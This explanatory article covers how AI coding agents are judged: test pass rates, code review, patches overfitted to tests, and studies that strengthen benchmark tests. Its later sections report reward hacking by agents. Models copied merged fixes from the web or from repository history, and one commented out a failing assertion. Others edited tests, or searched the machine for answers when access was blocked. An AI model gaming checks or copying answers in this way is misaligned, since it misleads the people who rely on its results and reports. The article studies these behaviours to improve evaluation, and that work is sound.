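# Judging AI coding systems by several signals: tests, review, revision, merging and what follows

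## How a code change is judged, and what a test pass leaves out

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading a code repository (a project's files and their history), editing the files and running commands. Researchers and AI companies mostly compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with automatic grading. Benchmarks usually grade a change with tests, which are small programs that run the changed code and compare its output with the right answer. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted change passes the tests.

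People who run software projects judge a change by more than its tests. They read it, argue about it, ask for revisions, and accept or reject it. If they accept it, they then maintain it for years. Most of this leaves records, which an evaluator can use alongside the tests.

### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a small open-source date library has a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A user finds that the library wrongly accepts 29 February 1900 as a valid date. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year, although 2000 was.

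The user opens an issue, a ticket in the project's public tracker. She records what she did, what happened and what she expected, so later readers can see what a fix is for. Issues are often incomplete, and in this one she mentions only 1900 because that is the year she ran into.

A contributor, human or agent, writes a patch (a list of lines to add and remove) and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can review before it enters the project. *Pull requests*, a documentation page from the code-hosting site GitHub, lists what a pull request collects in one place: the description and discussion, the commits (successive saved edits), the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows exactly which lines changed. The diff doesn't show what the contributor tried first or why they chose this version.

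Automated checks then run on the project's servers. They build the code, run the existing tests and perhaps scan for security problems, and each check leaves a result and usually a log. These show whether the change broke anything the project already tests for. GitHub's *Status checks* explains that a skipped job still reports "Success", even if the project made that check compulsory, so a green mark can mean that nothing ran. It also states that GitHub keeps check data for 400 days, then archives it and deletes it ten days later, so the evidence for an older pull request may be gone.

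Next, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and can accept or refuse changes, reads the diff. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines approval as a signal that the change is ready to merge. Reviewers look at much more than correctness. Under Google's guidance, as summarised in freeCodeCamp's *What Google taught me about code reviews*, they consider whether the change belongs in the codebase, whether it could be simpler, and whether another developer would understand it. Google mostly expects the author to have tested the code already. The review comments therefore record problems that the tests could not have detected.

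If the maintainer requests a test for the year 2000 and the contributor responds with new commits, that exchange is one revision round. Required checks must pass again on the latest commit, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. The revision history shows what the reviewer found wrong with the first version and roughly how much work it took to fix.

If the maintainer is satisfied, she merges the pull request, which means she accepts it into the project's code. The merge records that someone with authority decided the project should have this change, but the reasons may be recorded elsewhere or not at all. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels "merged" and "rejected" both leave out the comments, check results, commits and workflow reasons behind the decision. For example, a maintainer might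 close a good leap-year fix because somebody else's arrived an hour earlier.

The project then publishes a release, and users start to run the new code. If it causes trouble, a maintainer can revert it by opening a new pull request that undoes the old one, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes, or someone can write a follow-up fix, a later change that repairs the problem. Developers also go back to old review threads to find out why the code looks as it does, which Abseil's *Critique*, an account of Google's code review tool, calls "code archaeology". Only the record of what happens after release can show whether the change held up in use, but it is slow to arrive, and somebody has to connect the new bug with the old change.

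### How a benchmark task comes out of an old pull request

The best-known benchmark of this kind reuses that history. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ended up with 2,294 tasks, each with the following parts.

- **The repository before the fix**, at the exact commit on which the original contributor built the pull request.
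- **The issue text**, including any comments that people posted before the pull request's first commit. The cut-off is there to keep hints about the solution out.
- **The tests**, meaning the part of the pull request that touched test files.
- **The reference patch**, meaning everything else in the pull request. This is the human-written change that resolved the issue, and many papers call it the gold patch.

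The builders then ran the tests twice, once without the reference patch and once with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, and it checks behaviour that the repair should change. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, and it checks behaviour that the repair should leave alone. *StatePortal* (2026) notes that these labels depend on which two versions of the code are compared, so you have to run a test on both versions to label it and can't rely on reading the test's own code.

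Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test. A repair that arrived without one can't become a task, however important it was.

The agent gets the repository and the issue text. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a human-screened subset of the benchmark, explains that the agent does not see the tests. The grading software then takes a fresh copy of the old repository, installs it, adds the tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit.

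The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check that a patch doesn't break existing behavior. But Jimenez and colleagues ran only the test files that the original pull request had edited, so a patch can still pass if it breaks a part of the project those files don't test.

Later benchmarks keep most of this design. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions for Java and for issues that include images. SWE-Bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

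A grader like this can produce a false pass, by accepting a wrong or incomplete change, or a false failure, by rejecting a valid one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes ideal tests that would rule out both errors. They would verify all of the required behaviour, ignore unimportant implementation details, and resist shortcuts.

The same article gives a clear example of a false failure. An issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request for a diagram generator to read type hints. The original contributor named a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the issue doesn't include. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of the behaviour can run. SWE-bench's builders tried to filter out tasks whose tests depend on newly invented names,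 but this one got through.

These errors occur because contributors write the tests to validate one specific change, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The contributors weren't trying to set a standard for every possible solution. Auditors have since checked these benchmarks for both kinds of error.

False passes raise the score and false failures lower it. If an agent passes *P* tasks, *A* of them falsely, and has *B* false failures, it actually solved *P − A + B* tasks. In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, an agent might pass 60, with 10 false passes among them and 10 false failures among the rest. It actually solved 60, so the pass rate is correct, but 20 of the individual verdicts are wrong. Anyone who used those verdicts to decide which patches to keep would keep 10 incorrect patches and discard 10 correct ones.

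### Two patches, one test

Here is the leap-year function as the user found it. In Python, `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The library has two tests already, and the fix brings a third.

```python
assert is_leap(2024)        # pass-to-pass
assert not is_leap(2023)    # pass-to-pass
assert not is_leap(1900)    # fail-to-pass
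```

One contributor puts in the actual calendar rule:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Another does this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900
```

Both patches pass all three tests, and a benchmark would score them the same. The second is a superficial fix that removes the reported symptom but not the underlying problem, so the function still gets 1800 and 2100 wrong.

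Hiding the tests from the agent doesn't help much here, because the issue itself names the year that fails.

A contributor who half remembers the rule might also make a more innocent mistake and write `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. That version handles 1900 and 2100 correctly and passes every test, but it gets 2000 wrong, which the original function got right. The pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch this kind of damage, but none of them covers 2000.

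Real tasks can have tests this narrow. In one task from OpenAI's 2024 article, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The original fix added one line to the tests, which checks that same input. This is a sensible test for a project to add, but a patch that handled only that string would pass it. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes the general problem that a valid fail-to-pass test may cover only one case of an issue and steer the repair towards a partial patch.

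A test pass is good evidence about the behaviour that the tests exercised, in the environment where they ran. Any broader conclusion depends on an assumption about how the author worked. That assumption is usually safe with a human colleague, since few people would write `year != 1900` just to pass a test. It is arguably less safe with an agent whose developers trained or selected it for passing tests.

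*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) starts from a run in which the tests pass and a reviewer has a compact diff to review. Even if the patch is correct, the record of that run may not show whether a second run would produce the same result, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

### Every signal is a stand-in

Roughly, a project wants a coding agent to make useful changes at acceptable cost. Evaluators can't measure this directly, so they use proxy measures, which are easy to record and tend to correlate with it. These include pass rate, approvals, the number of revision rounds, merges and the absence of follow-up fixes.

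The `year != 1900` patch can do as well as possible on every proxy along the path described at the start of this section and still leave the function wrong. It passes the tests, and a tired reviewer approves the one-line diff without comment. The patch needs no revision rounds and is merged the same afternoon. No follow-up fix appears for a long time because hardly anyone enters a date in 2100, which the function still handles incorrectly.

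An attentive reviewer would have caught this in seconds. Collecting several signals helps because they don't all fail under the same conditions.

Proxies also miss the time reviewers spend on failed attempts. An agent might produce the correct leap-year rule on its tenth attempt, after a maintainer has spent the day rejecting the first nine. The successful pull request looks excellent on its own because its record doesn't include that work.

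The gap between pass rate and quality can also widen once people optimise for pass rate. Jarmak sketches a curve on which the proxy keeps rising after independently measured quality has peaked. The leap-year case suggests how that happens. If developers choose between agents by pass rate alone, an agent gains an advantage each time it passes the tests by special-casing the input mentioned in the issue.

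How much any of this matters depends on the project. Google's standard is that reviewers should favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health" of the system, even if it isn't perfect (quoted in Willison, 2019). The standard leaves open what counts as code health for a particular system.

The superficial fix is fine for a script that will run once to sort one person's photographs from 2024. Leaving the original bug in place is fine too, and the script isn't worth an hour of careful review.

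Suppose the same function were in a payments library that counts days to calculate interest on long loans. A version that gets 2000 wrong would make that year a day short, so every calculation that spans February 2000 would be off by a day. Other companies build on the library, so the wrong amounts would reach customers its maintainers don't know about, and correcting them later would mean reopening old accounts. A maintainer would be right to refuse a patch that passes every existing test until it included tests for 2000 and 2100.

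## Checking whether a passing patch fixes the problem

Researchers worried about patches like `year != 1900` well before coding agents existed. Early systems for automated program repair, such as GenProg, tried many small edits to a buggy program and kept one that passed the tests. Researchers in that field call a patch plausible if it passes its tests, and overfitted if it passes them but doesn't meet the intent behind them.

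*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the concern to two studies from 2015. In one, Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches and found that some passed the tests while breaking other functionality. Some test harnesses checked the program's output only loosely, and the PHP setup used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) adds that most of the plausible patches Qi's team examined prevented crashes by, in effect, deleting the feature in question.

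Smith and colleagues used one set of tests to guide automated repair and a second, independently written set to evaluate the patches. Better guiding tests led to patches that did better on the second set. Novice human programmers also overfitted their patches to the guiding tests.

Unlike those repair systems, a coding agent on SWE-bench can't see the tests used to judge it. But agents often write their own tests and revise their patches until those pass. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that measured the effect of this on 449 tasks, using two models that are now old. Of the 229 initial Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed a set of generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation. After the model revised its patches against the generated tests, 251 passed them, and 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden evaluation. For GPT-4o the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.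 Revision produced more false passes, but it still helped overall, since the number of Claude's patches that passed both sets of tests rose from 179 to 187.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check of 251 SWE-bench patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4. In that check, 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed the hidden tests. Reading patches one at a time is slow and has to be repeated for every new agent.

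### Comparing a patch with the reference patch

Differential testing speeds this up by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for different results. If you run the `year != 1900` patch and the real calendar rule on every year from 1800 to 2100, their results differ for 1800 and 2100.

Real projects have far too many possible inputs to test them all. PatchDiff, which Wang and colleagues presented in March 2025, uses a language model to search for inputs that expose differences in behavior between patches.

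1. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the developers' tests on both versions and records which functions call which. Whenever a test leads to a function that a patch changed, PatchDiff picks out the first non-test function along the way. Developers call that function directly in their tests, so they probably have definite expectations about it. It keeps at most ten such functions, preferring those closest to the change.
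3. For each function, it gives the model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. It asks for ten attempts and sends certain failed ones back for repair.
4. It runs each promising test 20 times on each version, and discards those that don't pass every time on one version and fail at least once on the other.
5. A person then reads the patches that behaved differently and decides which differences are errors.

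Wang and colleagues applied this to 877 passing patches from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) on SWE-bench Verified. They began with a simpler check, running all of each project's tests instead of only the test files that the original pull request had edited. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something, which lowered the agents' pass rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In one of them, CodeStory had changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, apparently making it incompatible with Django's existing decoding function. Django already had a test for the decoder, but the benchmark didn't run the file containing it.

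PatchDiff then found behavioural differences in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The full test suite had missed 215 of these.

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct. Suppose someone fixes the leap-year function correctly but starts it with `year = int(year)`. Their version accepts the text `"2024"`, while the reference patch crashes on it. The issue doesn't mention text, so neither behaviour contradicts it.

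Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't settle the other 51.

One of the 22 wrong patches was for SymPy, which rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that in a certain mode SymPy also rejected ordinary points. CodeStory's patch turned the check off in that mode, so SymPy accepted imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. PatchDiff's test caught this by trying to create an imaginary point. Half of the wrong patches likewise did what the issue asked but broke something else. Another six fixed the problem for only some legitimate inputs.

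In a typical unsettled case, saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib to a file with Python's `pickle` module raised an error. The agent's patch dropped the figure's link to its drawing canvas when saving and left that link empty after loading. With the reference patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading. The researchers found nothing in the issue or elsewhere that settled whether it needs to be.

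Wang and colleagues estimated the overall error rate by assuming that the checked sample was typical. At a rate of 22 in 77, about 74 of the 260 patches would be wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full test suite but PatchDiff did not flag them, which brings the total to about 97, or 11% of all passing patches. They report the effect on pass rates as 6.4 points in the body of the paper and 6.2 in the abstract.

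The 11% error rate counts every unsettled patch as correct. If they were all wrong, the rate would be about 31%. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, and the study can't narrow it down much because it lacks information about what the projects' developers wanted.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, cite the 29.6% figure as the share of patches that are behaviourally incorrect, but it is only the share for which PatchDiff found a difference.

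### Using deliberate mistakes to find missing tests

PatchDiff needs a submitted patch, while PROBE, Li and colleagues' tool, looks for gaps in the tests before any agent has submitted one.

It introduces small mistakes into copies of the reference patch, and each altered copy is called a program variant. If a variant still passes all the tests, the tests don't distinguish the right fix from that wrong one. For example, deleting `or year % 400 == 0` from the leap-year rule gives the incomplete version that passed all three tests. Adding `assert is_leap(2000)` would catch it, because that assertion passes on the reference patch and fails on the variant.

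PROBE does this at scale, using 32 kinds of mechanical edit (such as changing `==` to `!=`) and freer edits from GPT-5-mini. It then asks the model for tests that would expose each surviving variant.

The paper's main example is the SWE-bench task `django-11276`. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with harmless codes, and the issue asks to change how it writes those codes. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links. It first has to undo the escaping, so it must recognize the codes that `escape()` writes. The reference patch updates both functions. A patch from the agent Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still looked for the old codes.

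In simplified form, the tests look like this:

```python
assert escape(text) == text_with_new_codes   # developers' test
assert urlize(escaped_url) == correct_link   # test added by PROBE
```

Trae's patch passes the developers' test but fails the added one. PROBE found this gap in the tests without using Trae's patch. It had altered the `urlize()` part of the reference patch, and every test still passed, which meant that none of them exercised that path.

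On SWE-bench Verified, 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) had at least one surviving variant. That figure depends partly on a language model's judgement that the variants behave differently from the reference patch. PROBE's validated tests give a firmer figure: it produced 1,014 of them, covering 211 tasks. When Li and colleagues sampled the gaps, just over half came from tests that covered too few inputs. In one scikit-learn task, for example, every original test input gave the same result whether the code rounded a number or truncated it.

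Li and colleagues then re-graded the patches of ten leading agents. The agents' pass rates fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points, and 329 patches that had passed now failed. The researchers read 66 of these and found at most one doubtful rejection. Two more complete runs gave similar totals (353 and 312), so the result doesn't depend on one lucky set of generated tests.

### How far the scores move

Two other projects strengthened the same benchmark's tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write more tests based on the issue, the code and the existing tests. In a task from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, and the original test had values missing from both columns at once. UTBoost added a test with values missing from only one column, and a patch that had passed the original test failed with an error. Across SWE-bench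 Verified and a smaller subset called Lite, the project found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. The added tests, together with fixes to the software that reads the test logs, exposed 345 patches that had wrongly passed and changed 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated tests for lines of code near the fix that no existing test had reached. They then created plausible wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them, much as PROBE does. Their tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or about one in five, and changed the rank of all 30 agents.

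Five agents, all from 2025, appear in both the SWE-ABS and PROBE papers, so you can compare how the same submissions did on four sets of tests. The numbers are pass rates in percent, and the UTBoost column comes from the SWE-ABS paper.

| Submission | Original tests | With UTBoost | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
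| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 76.2 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

The patches are the same across each row, so any change in score comes from the tests. TRAE stays ahead of live-SWE-agent with PROBE's tests but falls behind it with SWE-ABS's. Atlassian's agent led ACoder on the original tests but falls behind it with both other sets. I wouldn't conclude much from any single swap, but a lead of a point or two on the original tests clearly doesn't mean much.

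The methods also find different mistakes, so a patch that passes one may well fail another. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost alongside PROBE with the same model, UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, with only 14 in common.

SWE-ABS might reject more patches because it finds more errors, or because its tests are too strict. Its lead example could fit either explanation. A Django issue is about changing how the framework passes a database password to another program. The added test uses a password that is a number instead of text, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the number. The reference patch does convert it, but the paper's summary of the issue contains nothing about numeric passwords.

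The authors inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks where the tests depended on details of the reference patch, and revised or removed the checks that did. With those 53 tasks excluded, SWE-ABS still rejects 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

### Tests that reject good patches

Some of the original tests are already too strict. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. It found tests that reject working solutions in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026). Wu and colleagues add that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

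The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because you would expect more unfair tests among tasks that a strong model keeps failing. It comes to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 have this fault, even if none of the other 362 do.

After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and in July 2026 it published a similar audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

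OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But a separate group collected publicly reported problems with the same tasks and revised 102 of the tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Aggarwal and Hu describe the revised benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*.

The OpenAI audit found far fewer tests that were too weak. The agents cited low coverage in 4.1% of tasks, and it was the engineers' most common complaint in 9.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests cut pass rates on a sample of 150 Pro tasks by 16.5 points on average. The groups' methods probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts, which help to reveal unfair tests but not patches that passed when they shouldn't have. The SWE-ABS team sampled only tasks that some agent had passed, and counted every previously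 passing patch that failed a new test. A reviewer can also judge a set of tests reasonable without thinking of the one input that breaks a particular patch.

Adding tests can't fix a test that is too strict. A patch has to pass every test, so adding more can only reject more patches, as Wu and colleagues point out. A good patch that the old tests rejected stays rejected, and each new test might reject another good patch. This can happen because the expected answer in a new test usually comes from running the reference patch. For example, if you generated a test by running the leap-year reference patch on the text `"2024"`, only patches that crash on that input would pass.

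To guard against this, PROBE rewrites the reference patch in equivalent ways, by renaming variables or rearranging `if` statements, and drops any test that fails on a rewrite. This removes tests tied to how the code is written, but not tests that require the crash, because every faithful rewrite crashes too. To catch those, PROBE relies on a language model to judge whether a test goes beyond the issue.

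Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure how often existing tests reject good patches. They used two language models to judge whether every reasonable fix for a task would pass its tests, and counted the tests as too strict only if both answers were no. By this measure, the tests were too strict for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in Pro. In one Verified task, a Django date field crashed if someone entered a very large year. The test requires the fixed field to return exactly `"0-0-0"`, a value that does not appear in the issue.

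They then had a model loosen the strict tests and re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these, 61% passed. If all of the passing patches were good, each of the top 30 agents would be credited with solving 33 to 60 more tasks.

Not all patches that pass a loosened test are good, since loosening a test also lets bad patches through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one. One loosened test would accept any absolute path containing the word "pylint", including a wrong one like `/tmp/pylint`.

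You can estimate the number of tasks really solved by putting both kinds of error into the formula *P − A + B*. The average agent in the SWE-ABS study passed 368 of the 500 tasks, and the stronger tests rejected 73 of those. Aggarwal and Hu's median gain from looser tests was 45. Taken at face value, these figures give 368 − 73 + 45 = 340, or 68% instead of 74%. The 68% is only a rough guide, because both corrections are probably too large and the two studies may not have used exactly the same agents. But the corrections change well over 100 individual verdicts while lowering the total by only six points.

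### A procedure for an evaluator

When a batch of patches has passed a benchmark or your own project's tests, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

The first check is to run the full test suite with the reference patch and again with the agent's patch, then examine every test that passes with the former and fails with the latter. Some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass or fail at random, so Wang and colleagues re-ran the disputed ones 20 times with the reference patch to weed these out. They also ignored tests that only checked things like trailing spaces. The logs are worth reading too, because grading software can misread them. In the UTBoost project, Yu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's grading software made errors such as misreading test names that ran over two lines, and that fixing these errors alone exposed 79 wrongly passed patches on SWE-bench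 Verified.

The next check is to run held-out tests, which the agent has never seen. Somebody should write them from the issue before reading the agent's patch, so that the patch doesn't influence what they test. The agent's own tests don't qualify. Running them on the unfixed code shows whether they detect the bug, but an agent that misunderstood the issue may have made the same mistake in both the patch and the tests. If you tell the agent that a held-out test failed and let it try again, you'll need a new one for the final check. Held-out tests also won't reveal whether the agent copied its answer from the web or the project's history.

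The next step is to run differential tests against the reference patch, but in everyday work there usually isn't one. You can still compare the patched program with the unfixed one on inputs unrelated to the issue, where the two should agree. This finds unintended changes elsewhere in the program's behavior, but not an incomplete fix.

The last step is to read a sample of patches by hand. The sample should include some patches on which the differential tests found nothing, because those tests miss some errors, and some that failed, because the tests may have been unfair. Reviewers should label each patch "right", "wrong" or "can't tell", and more than one person should read each patch if possible. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which professional developers judged 189 patches, with five reviewing each one, and all five agreed on only 118.

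Here is how the numbers might come out for an invented set of 200 tasks, of which an agent passed 120:

- The full suite and the held-out tests expose 12 wrong patches, which leaves 108.
- Differential tests flag 28 of the 108. You read all 28 and find 8 wrong, 2 right and 18 that you can't settle.
- You read 20 of the remaining 80 and find 1 wrong, which suggests about 4 in all.
- You read 20 of the 80 failed patches and find 3 that are fine, which suggests about 12 in all.

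About 24 of the passes were wrong and about 12 of the failures were unfair. If the 18 unsettled patches count as correct, the agent solved 120 − 24 + 12 = 108 tasks, or 54%, compared with a pass rate of 60%. If they count as wrong, it solved 90, or 45%. I'd report the whole range and say how small the samples were, since one more bad patch among the 20 unflagged ones would lower the estimate by another two points.

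## Checking how the agent arrived at a pass

Suppose the date library fixed its leap-year bug in 2019, and a benchmark now gives agents the 2018 version. Every release since the fix contains the correct rule. An agent that downloads one of these releases and copies the function will submit a patch that behaves exactly like the reference patch, so it will pass every check in the previous section.

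A pass therefore means that the agent either worked out the fix from the issue and the code, found the published fix, or satisfied the grader without solving the task, as `year != 1900` does. You need the transcript to tell a copied fix from a derived one. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a transcript as a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs.

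Evaluators often call both copying and gaming the grader "cheating" or "reward hacking". The words needn't imply bad intent on the model's part. In *Background*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it looks at whether a run violated the evaluator's intent and doesn't try to establish what the model understood.

### How answers leak

Most of these benchmarks reuse old bugs, so the fix is usually on the public web and can also be inside the test environment. Benchmark builders typically copy a project's whole history and restore the files to the old version. Unless they clean up properly, the later commits stay in the copy. During the training and evaluation runs for *Maco-RL* (2026), models recovered fixes from the history, leftover build files and a second copy of the source code.

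An agent can also game the grader without special-casing a tested input. CAISI gives an example from SWE-bench Verified in which an assertion failed because some keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but OpenAI's o4-mini commented out the assertion and passed.

### Cursor's audit

In 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and its own model, Composer, measured how often a coding agent copied known answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max working on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor was given the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed, and decided whether the agent had retrieved the known answer.

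It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, Opus found the merged pull request or the fixed file on the web and reproduced the change almost word for word. In 9%, it found the future commit in the repository's history. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from their environments, but Cursor used older copies.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness, which replaced the history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved package registries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

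Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than the amount of copying would suggest. If the 731 transcripts are the runs behind its 87.1% score, about 637 of them passed, and about 400 of those copied the fix. Counting those 400 as failures would lower the score to 32%, but Opus scored 73% when it couldn't easily copy. Apparently it could have solved most of the tasks where it copied the fix.

Copying accounts for only part of the drop. The stricter harness also removed help that an honest developer would use, such as online documentation and the history that explains older code. Broken tests contribute too, because some reject valid fixes that differ from the reference patch. An agent that stops copying that patch will start to fail those tasks, even when its own fix is correct.

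Some copying may have continued. CAISI had earlier found OpenAI's o3 using a package manager to install the newest version of a library and then reading its source. Cursor's approved registries may still have allowed this. No harness can stop a model from reproducing a fix that it saw in training.

The auditor could also be wrong, and Jain gives no error rate for it. Hiding the test results keeps it from being more suspicious of passes than failures, although the transcript often contains hints of the result. Repository history is probably the hardest to judge. In its guide for a similar judge, *FrogNano* (2026) treats reading past commits as normal debugging and reading the future fix as a leak, and identifies this distinction as the most common source of false positives.

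Model judges also disagree with one another. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild whole programs, gave them internet access, told them not to cheat, and had nine model judges review the runs for cheating. A majority of the judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a model, Composer, that competes with others it audited, and it prefers benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

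Cursor also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, in both harnesses. These are some of the pass rates in percent:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

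Composer starts almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 and ends more than four points behind. The size of each drop depends on the prompt. Jain reports that the model made more attempts to find the fix when the instructions told it to keep working without stopping.

### What other evaluators found

In late 2025, cheating by models looked like a minor problem. Hamin and Edelman report that CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and had people check each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, models found a solution by looking up newer code in 0.1% of transcripts and gamed the grader in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on a security benchmark where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified weakness.

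Those figures are lower bounds, and they come from older models and a different benchmark than Cursor's. CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grading software restores them.

Later models look for the answer even when it isn't available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, without network access or later commits. Nearly every model searched for the answer at some point, first in the repository's history and then, in some runs, across the rest of the machine. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none did on two of the easiest, one of which involved a malformed email address in a file header.

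In one run, GLM-5.3-flash recalled that FFmpeg had already fixed the bug and tried to download the fixed code. When that failed, it looked for later commits, found none, and worked out a fix from the code it had. An audit that records only successful copying would miss the attempt, while one that fails a run for any attempt would reject a fix the model derived itself.

Opus 4.8 was the exception among Gui's models. The only action flagged in its runs was a check of installed packages during a task about a build failure, and Gui considers that ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models have stopped hunting for answers, but this is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8. Different prompts or effort settings may explain the discrepancy. Either way, it's risky to assume that a cheating rate measured in one harness applies to another.

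It's also risky to assume that an agent's cheating rate on one kind of task will hold for another. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in ten categories of work. In the software category, a task counted against an agent if the agent searched the repository's history for the reference patch on any attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did this on none of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 10% and Kimi K3 on 53%. But Astra cheated in every episode of a category built on tedious calculations, and its average cheating rate across all ten categories was 47%.

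### Tasks with no honest pass

Instead of hunting through transcripts for shortcuts, an evaluator can set tasks that an agent can pass only by taking one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests from existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the specification. For the leap-year function, the change might look like this:

```python
assert not is_leap(1900)   # original test
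assert is_leap(1900)       # altered test
```

If the instructions state the calendar rule and give it priority over the tests, an agent can pass the altered test only by breaking the rule or tampering with the test. The pass rate then measures how often the agent does so.

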